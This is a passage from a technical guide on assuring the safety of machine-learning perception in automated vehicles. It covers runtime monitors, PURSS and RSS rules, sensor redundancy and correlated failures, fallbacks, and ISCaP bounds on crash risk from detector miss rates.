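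Conformal prediction gives a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, while an uncertainty wrapper estimates the chance that a single answer is wrong. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023, *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*) compared the two and found that the wrapper gave the most reliable estimates for single answers, and that combining both methods gave the sets that adapted best to each situation. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applies a wrapper to flow cytometry, a technique for analysing cells.

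Experts can check the rules in a decision tree for mistakes. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines a neural network's uncertainty with measured light, fog, rain and speed for a self-parking car. A decision tree learned the limits of safe operation from simulated drives. For a fast car in heavy rain, one of its rules accepts visibility below about 2.6 kilometres and rejects better visibility. This makes no physical sense and probably comes from gaps in the simulated data. An expert can spot and remove such a rule in a decision tree, but would find this much harder in a neural network.

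### Measure how unfamiliar an input is

Czarnecki and Salay suggest detecting unfamiliar inputs by **reconstruction error**. Developers use the development images, without labels, to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a small set of numbers and then rebuilds it. If the network rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably unlike the development data. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes such methods as potentially simple and interpretable, but notes that they struggle with noisy or high-dimensional data. Camera images can be both. The methods can also miss unfamiliar images that are easy to rebuild, such as near-uniform grey fog.

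**Feature distance** measures how far a new image's features lie from those of the development images. Features are the detector's internal values that summarise an image. The software can use the distance to the nearest neighbours or the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the normal spread of each feature. A deviation of 5 is large if the feature's standard deviation is 1, but ordinary if it is 5.

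The **energy score** uses the raw class scores f₁, f₂ and so on, before the network converts them into probabilities:

E = −ln Σ exp(fᵢ)

Suppose one image produces raw scores of 10 for "pedestrian" and 5 for "cyclist", and another produces 3 and −2. The probability of "pedestrian" is 99.3 per cent for both images, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. The energies are about −10 and −3. The second image's higher energy shows that neither class scored strongly, which suggests an unfamiliar input.

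### What the monitors catch

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives error and false-alarm figures for three kinds of monitor in a runway study. The detector made an error on 20 per cent of the 2,212 synthetic test images. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the permitted range. Another flagged images with unusual brightness, saturation, detail or number of edges. The third compared values from the detector's last layer with those from its correct detections in training. The percentages below are derived from the paper's results.

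| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct images rejected | Share of rejected images with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Unusual image | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Detector's internal values | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% | 24% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would catch an error in 20 per cent of its rejections. The first two monitors did barely better, so most of the errors they caught were due to the number of images they rejected. Only the monitor of internal values was clearly better than chance, but it missed four in five errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many usable images for safety-critical use.

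The results changed when they added noise, blur, fog or brightness to the images. With the lightest noise, the image monitor rejected almost every image, including the 68 per cent that the detector still handled correctly, and the monitor of internal values caught 12 per cent of the errors. With the strongest noise, the detector failed on 82 per cent of images, and the share of errors caught by the monitor of internal values fell to 6 per cent. This monitor did worse because the noise distorts the values it relies on.

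The image monitor was deliberately simple, and a more advanced one might do better. It missed most of the errors caused by a moderate frosted blur, so its success with noise does not extend to other disturbances.

### A thousand false alarms for each true one

Unfamiliar inputs are rare in normal driving, so even a low false-alarm rate is a problem. If one frame in 100,000 is unfamiliar, a monitor that detects every such frame but also flags 1 per cent of familiar ones will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each true one. At ten frames a second, that is one false alarm every ten seconds on average.

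The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half of the alarms to be true. Many benchmark papers set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar inputs pass, which would produce 5,000 false alarms in this example. A good result at that threshold is therefore weak evidence that a car could use the monitor.

Developers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur once in a million frames. But low sun that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next few as well, so developers have to measure false alarms per hour on continuous recordings. They can accept more false alarms if the car responds by slowing down slightly than if it stops, because slowing is less disruptive.

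These monitors could also supply a measure of F7 that Czarnecki and Salay propose, the frequency of novel inputs. This frequency can reveal a widespread mismatch, but not an occasional strange object, because such objects are too rare to change it noticeably. In the example above, the unfamiliar frames would raise the share of frames flagged only from 1 to 1.001 per cent. If a misaligned camera raised it to 3 per cent, the change would be obvious.

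### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A network can correctly recognise a pedestrian in a costume it has never seen, yet fail on an ordinary street scene. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) therefore argues that researchers should judge monitors by whether they detect wrong outputs, and calls the inputs that cause these errors "out-of-model-scope". *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) similarly complains that researchers often justify their detectors by the need to catch a classifier's failures, but then test whether the detectors can recognise images from a different dataset. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) found that methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs are poorly suited to detecting failures.

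Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many of these methods do not even measure unfamiliarity. Some treat high uncertainty as a sign of it, but a model can also be uncertain about something familiar, such as a pedestrian half hidden by a van. Others rely on feature distance, which can miss unfamiliar objects. If a network trained to separate cars from pedestrians has learned mainly to look for wheels, an unknown machine on wheels would have features close to those of a car. Li, Lu and colleagues report that larger models, more data and training with examples of unfamiliar inputs do not remove the problem.

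*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer, because it is often unclear which distribution an input should belong to, and redefines the term by how well the model performs on the input. This definition fits the safety goal better. But the car cannot measure that performance without a label, so engineers still have to predict errors from indirect signals.

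Dario and colleagues keep both kinds of monitor and give each its own task. Their noise experiment supports using both, because the monitor of internal values failed on images that the simpler monitor rejected. Unfamiliar inputs are also worth flagging when the network handles them correctly, because the developers' test results apply only to conditions like those they tested. Outside those conditions, the safety case has no evidence that the next output will be right.

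Engineers can also look for errors by checking whether the parts of an output are consistent with each other. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method that satellite-navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. The network locates several points on the runway and estimates an uncertainty for each. If no single aircraft position fits all the points within those uncertainties, the system can reject the output. The check would miss an error that shifts all the points so that they fit a different aircraft position.

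For a pedestrian detector, the most useful test of any of these signals is to count how many missed pedestrians the signal flags at a fixed number of false alarms per hour. Developers should run this test on whole recordings, because the detector produces no box for a missed pedestrian and so there is no confidence or margin to check. They should also include conditions they did not use to tune the monitor, since they cannot anticipate everything that will be unfamiliar.

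## Make the system safe despite the uncertainty that remains

A warning that an image is doubtful makes a car safer only if the car then behaves differently. An error does no harm if the car's actions already allow for it. Developers can therefore make a source of uncertainty harmless even if they cannot remove it.

In his slides, Czarnecki defines a misperception as irrelevant to safety if the same actions are safe in the perceived state and in the true one. Weast (2020), writing for the chipmaker Intel in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, argues that developers shouldn't count such errors as sensing failures. One of his examples is a car overlooking an object 50 metres off the side of the road. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* similarly rates each perception failure by the risk it poses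 to the car's planned path, so even a large error can get a low rating.

### Allow only actions that are safe in every possible state

To apply this idea, engineers need a definition of a safe action. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), provides one. Its five rules cover keeping a safe distance from the car in front, not cutting in recklessly, yielding to someone who wrongly takes the right of way, driving cautiously where the view is limited, and avoiding any crash that the car can avoid without causing another. Engineers express the rules as formulas. In simplified form, the minimum distance to the car in front is

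d = v·t + v²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

Here v is the car's own speed, t is its response time, and b is the braking it can rely on. For the car in front, w is its speed and c is the hardest braking to expect from it. The full formula also allows for the car behind speeding up during its response time. If both cars drive at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), with t = 0.5 seconds, b = 6 metres per second squared and c = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is about 34 metres.

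RSS assumes perfect perception. If the car in front is driving at 28 metres per second, the safe distance is 41 metres. A car that overestimates that speed and keeps only 34 metres is following too closely, with no sign that it is breaking the rule.

In *PURSS*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) extend the rules to uncertain perception. The perception system reports a set of possible states, for example an interval instead of a single speed, or "road user" instead of "cyclist". The car may take an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. In the slides of their talk, the front car's speed is 30 metres per second with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an interval of 29 to 31 at 68 per cent confidence and 28 to 32 at 95 per cent. The table shows how using these intervals affects the following distance in the example above.

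| Lowest front-car speed allowed for | Chance that the true speed is lower | Distance to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 50% | 34 m |
| 29 m/s | 16% | 37 m |
| 28 m/s | 2.3% | 41 m |
| 24 m/s | 1 in a billion | 54 m |

The last row assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution out to six standard deviations, which a few thousand test measurements cannot confirm.

The method may allow an unsafe action if the true state lies outside the set. Conformal margins can supply part of the set, but the set must also include the possibility that the detector missed a pedestrian.

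Broader classes would have helped in Tempe, where Uber's software kept reclassifying the woman with the bicycle. Under PURSS, the software could have reported a single class covering vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The car would then have had to allow for every path any of them might take, including one across its lane.

*Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) starts from the permitted risk instead. It limits the probability that the car keeps less distance than RSS would require if the car could perceive everything. In a simulated motorway merge, changing that limit shifted the balance between safety and progress.

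### Why one detector can have two thresholds

The confidence a car needs depends on what it will do with the answer. In his 2019 slides, Czarnecki divides the view of the lane ahead into classes. The lane is either clear or obstructed, and an obstruction is either stationary or a vehicle driving ahead. He gives these example requirements:

| Question | Required precision | Permitted error probability | Share of the time |
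|---|---|---|---|
| Is the lane obstructed? | Distance to 5 cm | 10⁻⁹ | 100% |
| Is the obstruction a vehicle ahead? | Distance to 25 cm, speed to 0.5 m/s | 10⁻⁴ | 90% |

The slides do not state whether the probabilities apply per hour or per decision.

A car that mistakes an obstructed lane for a clear one may drive straight into the obstruction, so the limit on this error is very strict, and the car must always have an answer to whether the lane is clear. If the car detects an obstruction but can't identify which kind it is, it can prepare to stop, which avoids hitting either kind. Identifying the kind mainly determines whether the car may follow the obstruction instead, so the car can do without this second answer up to a tenth of the time.

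The same network can serve both purposes. Suppose it gives a probability of 60 per cent for a vehicle, 40 per cent for a stationary object and less than one in a billion for a clear lane. Neither "vehicle" nor "stationary object" is certain enough to meet the 10⁻⁴ limit, but the answer "obstructed" meets the 10⁻⁹ limit if the probabilities are well calibrated.

The looser limit still needs a justification, because the car could crash if it mistakes a stationary lorry for a moving one and tries to follow it. A limit of 10⁻⁴ is enough only if the car can detect the error in time. It could do so from the distance to the obstruction, which it measures to the stricter standard and which would shrink faster than expected for a moving lorry.

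The 10⁻⁹ limit is a bigger problem. Czarnecki concludes in the same slides that nobody can currently assure machine learning to the level of certainty that collision avoidance requires. He sees it as useful for reducing risk earlier, by anticipating dangers. A developer who accepts this needs something other than machine learning to meet the limit, such as a sensor that measures distance directly.

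### Act on the riskiest state that fits the output

PURSS checks an action against every state in the set. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, choose one state from the set and let the car act on that. They start from a "perception contract", which specifies, for each true state, the set of outputs that the perception system may produce. The contract has to meet two conditions:

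- **Conformance.** The real perception system's output always lies within the set.
- **Correctness.** The car stays safe whichever output in the set it receives.

On the road, only the network's output is available, so Miao and colleagues reverse the contract to find all the true states that could have produced that output. If the network reports a gap of 20 metres to the car in front, and the contract allows that output for any true gap from 14 to 25 metres, the car acts as if the gap were 14 metres.

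They prove that a car corrected in this way remains safe, assuming that the car would be safe with perfect perception, that the perception system conforms to the contract, and that any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. Because the perception system conforms to the contract, the true state is in the set, so the chosen state is at least as risky as the true one. An action that is safe in the chosen state is therefore also safe in the true one.

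The last assumption is reasonable for the distance to the car in front, because braking for a short gap also avoids a collision if the gap is longer. It is less reasonable for steering. Miao and colleagues use the car's distance from the centre of its lane as an example of risk. A car near the left edge should steer right, but steering right near the right edge would take it out of the lane. If the set contains both positions, no single state leads to an action that is safe for both. PURSS would at least reveal the conflict, because no steering action would pass its check.

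Miao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that follows its lane and the vehicle ahead. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With two standard neural networks, it was safe in only nine, all in clear weather. In the other 45, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe. On average, the corrected car took 2.8 per cent longer than a car with perfect perception.

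The 12 remaining failures occurred because the perception system did not conform to the contract. Miao and colleagues had estimated the sets of possible states from three hours of simulated driving, using a network that outputs a range of answers. On new data, the set contained the true state in 91.2 per cent of cases, so the theorem did not cover the other 8.8 per cent. The results also depended on the controller. With the same networks, the correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller, 12 with another and only six with the third.

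### Tell a driving agent how uncertain its perception is

Developers could also give the uncertainty to a driving program and let it learn how to respond. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) tests this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. In a simulator, the program had to drive 150 metres along a straight road behind two vehicles that kept braking. It could only accelerate or brake. It was rewarded for driving fast and for finishing, and penalised for colliding or taking too long.

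Grabowsky and colleagues created perception errors by deleting vehicles from an agent's map of the road. They trained one agent on correct maps and two on faulty ones. One of these two also received a code identifying the missing vehicles, such as the one directly ahead. They tested all three agents in trials where the errors kept changing.

| | Trained on correct maps | Trained on faulty maps, not informed | Trained on faulty maps, informed |
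|---|---|---|---|
| Trials finished | 0% | 58% | 33% |
| Average distance driven | 53 m | 133 m | 116 m |
| Time spent braking | 22% | 70% | 57% |
| Average gap to the vehicle ahead | 23 m | 38 m | 29 m |

The agent that had never experienced errors always failed. The uninformed agent learned to drive defensively all the time. The informed agent kept a larger gap when a vehicle ahead was missing from the map and a smaller one when the map was correct. Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the informed agent adapts to the situation and is generally faster. But its completion rate was 25 percentage points lower than the uninformed agent's, and even with correct maps it was 10 points lower.

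The reward for speed may explain this, because the informed agent could use the extra information to drive closer to the limit. Chance in training may also have contributed, since the comparison uses one selected agent per condition. In either case, the result does not support the assumption that a driving program becomes safer once it receives an uncertainty estimate. Real estimates are also far less accurate than the code in this experiment. A fixed rule like that of PURSS would prevent the program from using the information to drive faster.

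### Combine many unreliable detections

A decision can be more reliable than the detections it is based on. *Safer Than Perception* (Fränzle and Hein, 2024) considers a car that divides the road ahead into a grid of 15 cells and classifies each as empty or occupied. The car may swerve only if it finds an obstacle. If one cell classified as occupied is enough, a single error can trigger the swerve. But if every obstacle that matters fills at least six cells, the car can require up to six such cells before it swerves. With perfect perception, this stricter requirement would not change its decisions.

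In their example, the classifier detects an occupied cell 85 per cent of the time and reports an empty one as occupied 20 per cent of the time. The results are for an obstacle that fills exactly six cells.

| Positive cells required | Car swerves although the road is clear | Car recognises a real obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 99.9998% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 99.2% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% |

Fränzle and Hein propose an optimisation that maximises the share of justified manoeuvres while keeping needless ones below a chosen limit. They had not yet finished implementing it.

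They calculated their figures by assuming that errors in different cells are independent. They expect correlations in practice and leave them to later work, but they also claim that the benefit grows exponentially with a finer grid. That is doubtful, because smaller neighbouring cells share more sensor data. With a correlation of 0.1 between cells, the 6.1 per cent in the last row would rise to about 15 per cent, calculated in the same way as for Pai's 12 images.

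### Redundant sensors and shared failures

Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, work on different physical principles, so they should share fewer errors than neighbouring cells of one grid. Developers rely on this to meet limits they could not test directly. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* sets a target of at most one accident from a sensing mistake per billion hours. Checking this directly would take over a billion hours of driving, or recordings from 3.3 million cars for a year. The paper calculates that about 100,000 examples for each sensing system would be enough if the systems' errors are approximately independent.

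Weast proposes two channels, one with only cameras and one with radar and lidar, each able to drive the car safely without the other. If each has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. A fleet of 100 cars could test each channel in a few months. Weast calls the combined system 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but it would be 2,000 times safer by his own figure of one injury crash per 50,000 hours for humans.

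The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. In general,

P(both fail) = P(A fails) · P(B fails, given that A fails)

| Share of A's failures that B shares | Chance per hour that both fail |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent) | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁵ |
| 60% | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |

If only 1 per cent of one channel's failures are shared, the combined system fails at 100 times the rate the multiplication gives. Weather alone could cause this. Suppose the car spends 1 per cent of its time in fog, and each channel fails once in 100 hours there and never in clear air. Each then fails once in 10,000 hours on average, as Weast requires. Even if the channels fail independently within the fog, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶. Developers should therefore multiply the rates separately for each condition and then average the results.

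Other causes affect the processing behind the sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts that it is reasonable to assume sensors fail independently in some isolated conditions, such as when low sun blinds a camera but not a radar. That assumption is less reasonable for software faults that freeze or delay sensor data before the system combines it. Calibration faults are also hard to catch, because they shift the measured positions of objects while every sensor still appears to work normally.

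Having two sensors does not guarantee redundancy either. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) simulated camera faults and found that two detectors that compare images from a pair of cameras performed much worse when only one camera had a severe brightness fault. If such a system fails whenever either camera does, and each camera has a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, the combined rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁴. Weast similarly criticizes systems that merge all their sensors into one channel.

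Neural networks can share errors even when their developers try to make those errors independent. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained networks to recognise handwritten characters and small photographs. They varied the training data, the network design and the starting values, but the errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation close to 0.6. For two channels with equally rare failures, this correlation corresponds to the last row of the table.

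Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively, but the errors still weren't independent enough to save as much test data as hoped. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. These were small academic tasks, so the figure of 0.6 does not transfer to a camera and a radar, but it does show that training networks separately is not evidence that their errors are independent.

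Testing for independence also takes a long time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at most one in 10,000 failures of one channel coincides with a failure of the other, a developer would have to observe about 30,000 failures of the first channel with the second working each time. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that takes 300 million hours, as long as testing the complete system against a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. The developer therefore has to argue from causes, by listing everything that could make both channels fail, such as fog, a shared clock, a shared map or the same faulty labels, and testing both channels together under each.

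### The price of caution

Redundancy can also increase needless braking. If the car brakes whenever either of two channels detects an obstacle, it misses a pedestrian only when both channels do, but it also brakes for every false alarm from either one. If each channel causes needless braking once in 100 hours, the car brakes needlessly about once every 50 hours. If the car brakes only when both channels detect an obstacle, false alarms become rare, but a miss by one channel is enough to cause a crash. With three channels, the car can follow the majority. If the channels' errors are independent, this reduces both misses and false alarms compared with a single channel, but it requires a third set of sensors.

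Weast writes that human drivers often follow too closely, so some needless braking will end in a rear-end collision. Yet in the same paper he considers false alarms mainly a matter of comfort, because needless braking causes no crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance.

Caution also makes a car less useful. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that more cautious behaviour may slow the car's progress, and leave the trade-off to future work. Czarnecki notes that RSS already leads to more conservative driving than people are used to, for example when cars negotiate a merge. The 54-metre gap calculated above would make this worse, because in dense traffic other drivers would keep moving into the gap and the car would have to drop back each time.

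When no normal action is safe for every possible state, the car needs a fallback, such as slowing down, handing over to a driver, pulling over or stopping in its lane. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops in a town may block an ambulance. Stopping is a good fallback for a train if the signals keep other trains away, but an aircraft on its final approach cannot stop, so the crew has to break off the landing and try again.

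A fallback can do more harm than good. In an invented example, suppose a car makes an emergency stop whenever its monitor reports an unfamiliar input, and the monitor raises 1,000 false alarms for each true one, as calculated earlier. Suppose also that one true alarm in 100 would otherwise have ended in a crash, and that one needless stop in 10,000 causes a rear-end collision. For every 100 true alarms, the emergency stops then prevent one crash, but the 100,000 false alarms cause ten. If the car instead slows down gently, and only one needless slowdown in a million causes a collision, the false alarms cause 0.1 crashes for each one prevented, provided that slowing down is enough to prevent it.

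A fallback also depends on perception. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Staying stopped would have been safer, but the software could have selected that response only if it had accounted for the possibility that someone was under the car.

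Developers should therefore treat the fallback as another driving function with its own hazards, and add its expected harm to the car's total risk. An assessor can ask how many times the fallback activates per 1,000 kilometres, where the car stops, and what the car must perceive correctly to get there.

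## Add up the test results into a bound on risk

By this stage, an assessor has miss rates for many conditions and records of how often each condition occurs, but can't compare these directly with an acceptance criterion, which limits crashes. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) found the same gap in published safety cases. One template it reviewed gives as example claims that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images containing them. The template does not explain how the detector's performance affects the crash rate.

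Their own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), connects the two with a series of formulas. Developers can use these to divide a permitted crash rate among perception errors, much as Pai did for airport signs, or to turn measured error rates into an upper bound on the crash rate.

### From a crash rate to errors in single frames

ISCaP puts an upper bound on the probability that a crash caused by misperception occurs at a randomly chosen frame. A frame is one set of sensor data together with the detector's output. The calculation assumes that every other part of the car works as designed.

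Developers begin by listing hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving situation with a sequence of errors that could cause a crash in it. For example, a car is waiting to turn left, and its detector misses an oncoming vehicle for so many frames that the car pulls out. If the patterns do not overlap, their risks add up:

P(crash) ≤ U + Σ Bᵢ

Here Bᵢ is the bound for pattern i, and U is a bound on crashes from patterns that nobody listed. Each Bᵢ is a product of three factors:

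Bᵢ = K · M · E

K is the crash rate, the probability of a crash given that both the situation and the errors occur. M is the misperception rate, the probability of the errors in that situation. E is the exposure, the frequency of the situation per frame.

Since M depends heavily on light, weather and clutter, developers split it again by viewing condition:

M = Σ Mⱼ · Vⱼ

Mⱼ is the misperception rate under condition j, and Vⱼ is the share of situations in which that condition holds. CV-HAZOP can supply the list of conditions, and a "nominal" condition covers everything else.

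Mⱼ still describes a whole sequence of errors, whereas a detector test measures errors in single frames. Developers therefore need a formula, called the "linking expression", to convert one into the other. Its form depends on the cause of the errors. Salay and colleagues treat errors caused by rain as independent from frame to frame, but errors caused by a reflective car body will recur in every frame.

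| Quantity | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Crash rate K | Simulated drives with errors added on purpose, or the cautious value 1 |
| Exposure E | The hazard analysis for the whole vehicle |
| Share of each condition Vⱼ | Weather records, vehicle sales figures or driving data |
| Error rate in single frames | Labelled test data from that situation and condition |
| Unlisted patterns U | Evidence that the hazard analysis is complete |

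For the single-frame error rate, developers use an upper confidence limit instead of the measured value:

q = m + 2.58 · √(m(1 − m)/N)

Here m is the error rate measured in N frames, and 2.58 is the multiplier for a 99 per cent confidence interval.

The test counts only errors that belong to the pattern. If the pattern concerns a car stopped ahead, a missed car on the other side of the road does not count. This makes the metric more relevant to safety than average precision. The metric's printed formula gives the share of frames without the error, but the results tables use the share with it, so anyone who copied the formula into software would get about 0.95 instead of 0.05.

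When developers retrain the detector, they only have to measure the single-frame error rates again. Software can then recalculate the other bounds.

### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues work through one pattern in detail, in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle and the car's detector keeps missing the vehicle. The detector, PointPillars, uses lidar, but the method would be the same for a camera. The test data come from KITTI, which was recorded in and around a small German city on clear summer days. The detector processes 10 frames a second, and the speed limit is 40 kilometres an hour (11.11 metres per second).

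Normally the car brakes gently, at 2.01 metres per second squared, and stops 4 metres behind the other vehicle. Stopping from 40 kilometres an hour takes about 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames. If the software loses track of the stopped vehicle, the car may stop braking and speed up again.

Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to find the shortest interruption that makes a collision unavoidable. It lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 metres from the stopped vehicle, with the car accelerating at 3.02 metres per second squared. These figures are consistent with the car's braking limit. The car speeds up from about 7.9 to 9.4 metres per second during the interruption and then has about 15.5 metres left, almost exactly the distance it needs to stop at its hardest braking of 2.86 metres per second squared.

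At 10 frames a second, 0.48 seconds is about five frames. The tracking software also remembers an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash requires at least 9 + 5 = 14 misses. Salay and colleagues count every approach with 14 or more misses, even if the misses are not consecutive. If misses are independent, the linking expression is

Mⱼ = Σ C(55, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to k = 55

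An earlier formula in the paper starts this sum at one miss, which must be a misprint, because the published results match a sum that starts at 14.

They distinguish crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, from ordinary ones:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate m | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| 99% upper bound on the miss rate q | 0.067 | 0.110 |
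| Bound on the chance of 14 or more misses Mⱼ | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes Vⱼ | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to M | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ per approach, or about one in 10,000. Salay and colleagues set the crash rate K to 1, which is cautious because some approaches with 14 scattered misses would end safely. For the exposure E, they assume a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. The car travels 1.11 metres per frame, so E = 1.11/500 ≈ 0.0022. Multiplying the three factors gives a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame.

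### Why 67 frames dominate the result

The calculations in this subsection use the case study's data but do not come from the paper.

Crowded scenes have a lower measured miss rate than ordinary scenes, but they account for 89 per cent of the combined bound because only 67 crowded frames were available. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same measured rate, the upper bound on their miss rate would be about 0.059 instead of 0.110, and the combined bound would fall nearly ninefold, to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The most useful next step is therefore to label more crowded scenes.

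The effect is so large because the linking expression rises steeply with the miss rate per frame. Raising that rate from 0.067 to 0.110 makes 14 misses about 180 times as likely.

This steepness also magnifies any error in q. The formula for q uses the normal approximation, which Salay and colleagues consider adequate for more than 30 frames. But a miss rate of 0.045 in 67 frames means only three misses, too few for the approximation to work well. The exact binomial method gives an upper limit of about 0.154 instead of 0.110, which raises the combined bound about 16-fold, to 1.6 × 10⁻³ per approach.

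Even the published bound is too high to show that the car is acceptably safe. With one approach every 500 metres, it allows one crash about every 5,000 kilometres, or every 125 hours at 40 kilometres an hour. Weast's figure for human drivers was one injury crash per 50,000 hours, a rate 400 times lower. Not every collision with a stopped car injures someone, but the gap is large, and the bound covers only one pattern.

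The bound does not show that the detector is dangerous either. If the measured miss rates were exactly right and misses were independent, the probability of 14 misses would be about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, or one crash per 850,000 kilometres. The published bound is about 170 times higher, entirely because it allows for limited test data.

### Misses that come together

Salay and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a reasonable assumption for typical cars but not for unusual ones. If the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss that car in every later frame. Suppose it never recognises one stopped vehicle in 1,000, perhaps a trailer with an odd load. Such vehicles add only 0.001 to the miss rate per frame, but they lead to a crash in one approach in 1,000, which is ten times the published bound.

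Much weaker dependence also matters. For ordinary scenes, where the miss rate is 0.067, a correlation of 0.01 raises the chance of 14 misses from 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ to about 7 × 10⁻⁴, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 5 per cent. These figures come from the method used earlier for Pai's correlated images.

The pattern is defined cautiously, which compensates for part of this. The tracker loses a vehicle only after nine misses in a row, and if misses were independent, that would happen in about one ordinary approach in a billion. The published bound is therefore far too pessimistic if misses are independent, but it could be far too optimistic if the detector overlooks whole vehicles. Developers can find out which is true by running the detector on recordings of many separate approaches and counting how many contain nine consecutive misses.

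### The unquantified remainder

The case study gives no value for U, the bound on unlisted patterns. The total is therefore U + 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, which an assessor cannot compare with any threshold. The analysis also assumes that the detector makes no other errors once it finds the stopped car. But the detector could place the car in the wrong lane, or the system could classify the car as moving.

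For a complete safety case, Salay and colleagues suggest using a list of pre-crash scenarios from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA. The scenarios account for 99.4 per cent of reported crashes involving light vehicles, so the remaining 0.6 per cent could be the basis for U. They state that this assumes data on crashes involving human drivers also apply to automated cars.

That assumption is doubtful, because automated cars can crash in ways that human drivers rarely do, for instance after braking for an obstacle that isn't there. The 0.6 per cent is also a share of crashes, not a probability per frame, so developers would have to multiply it by a crash rate before adding it to the other bounds. More directly, developers can apply the Good–Turing method to the car's own test record to estimate how often new kinds of failure still appear.

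### Several 99 per cent bounds do not make a 99 per cent total

The case study combines estimates of two miss rates and the share of crowded scenes. Each estimate has a 99 per cent confidence interval, with a 1 per cent chance of missing the true value. The chance that at least one of the three intervals misses can be as high as 3 per cent, so only 97 per cent confidence in the total is guaranteed, even if every other assumption is correct.

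A full safety case would need many more estimates, such as 100 miss rates for 20 patterns with five viewing conditions each. If each estimate had a 99 per cent confidence interval and their errors were independent, all 100 intervals would be correct only 37 per cent of the time. The total could still be a valid upper bound on the risk when one interval is wrong, because the other bounds are usually higher than the true rates, but the developer could no longer claim 99 per cent confidence in it without further analysis.

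A simple remedy is to divide the permitted chance of error among the estimates. For 99 per cent confidence in all 100 estimates together, each needs a 99.99 per cent interval. The multiplier in the formula for q then rises from 2.58 to about 3.89, which makes each margin about 50 per cent wider. Because the linking expression is steep, these wider margins make the bound on risk much higher, unless the developer collects more data.

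Salay and colleagues say that confidence needs more systematic treatment throughout ISCaP. The intervals also don't account for uncertainty about the list of patterns or the physics behind the 14 misses.

### How much testing a low failure rate takes

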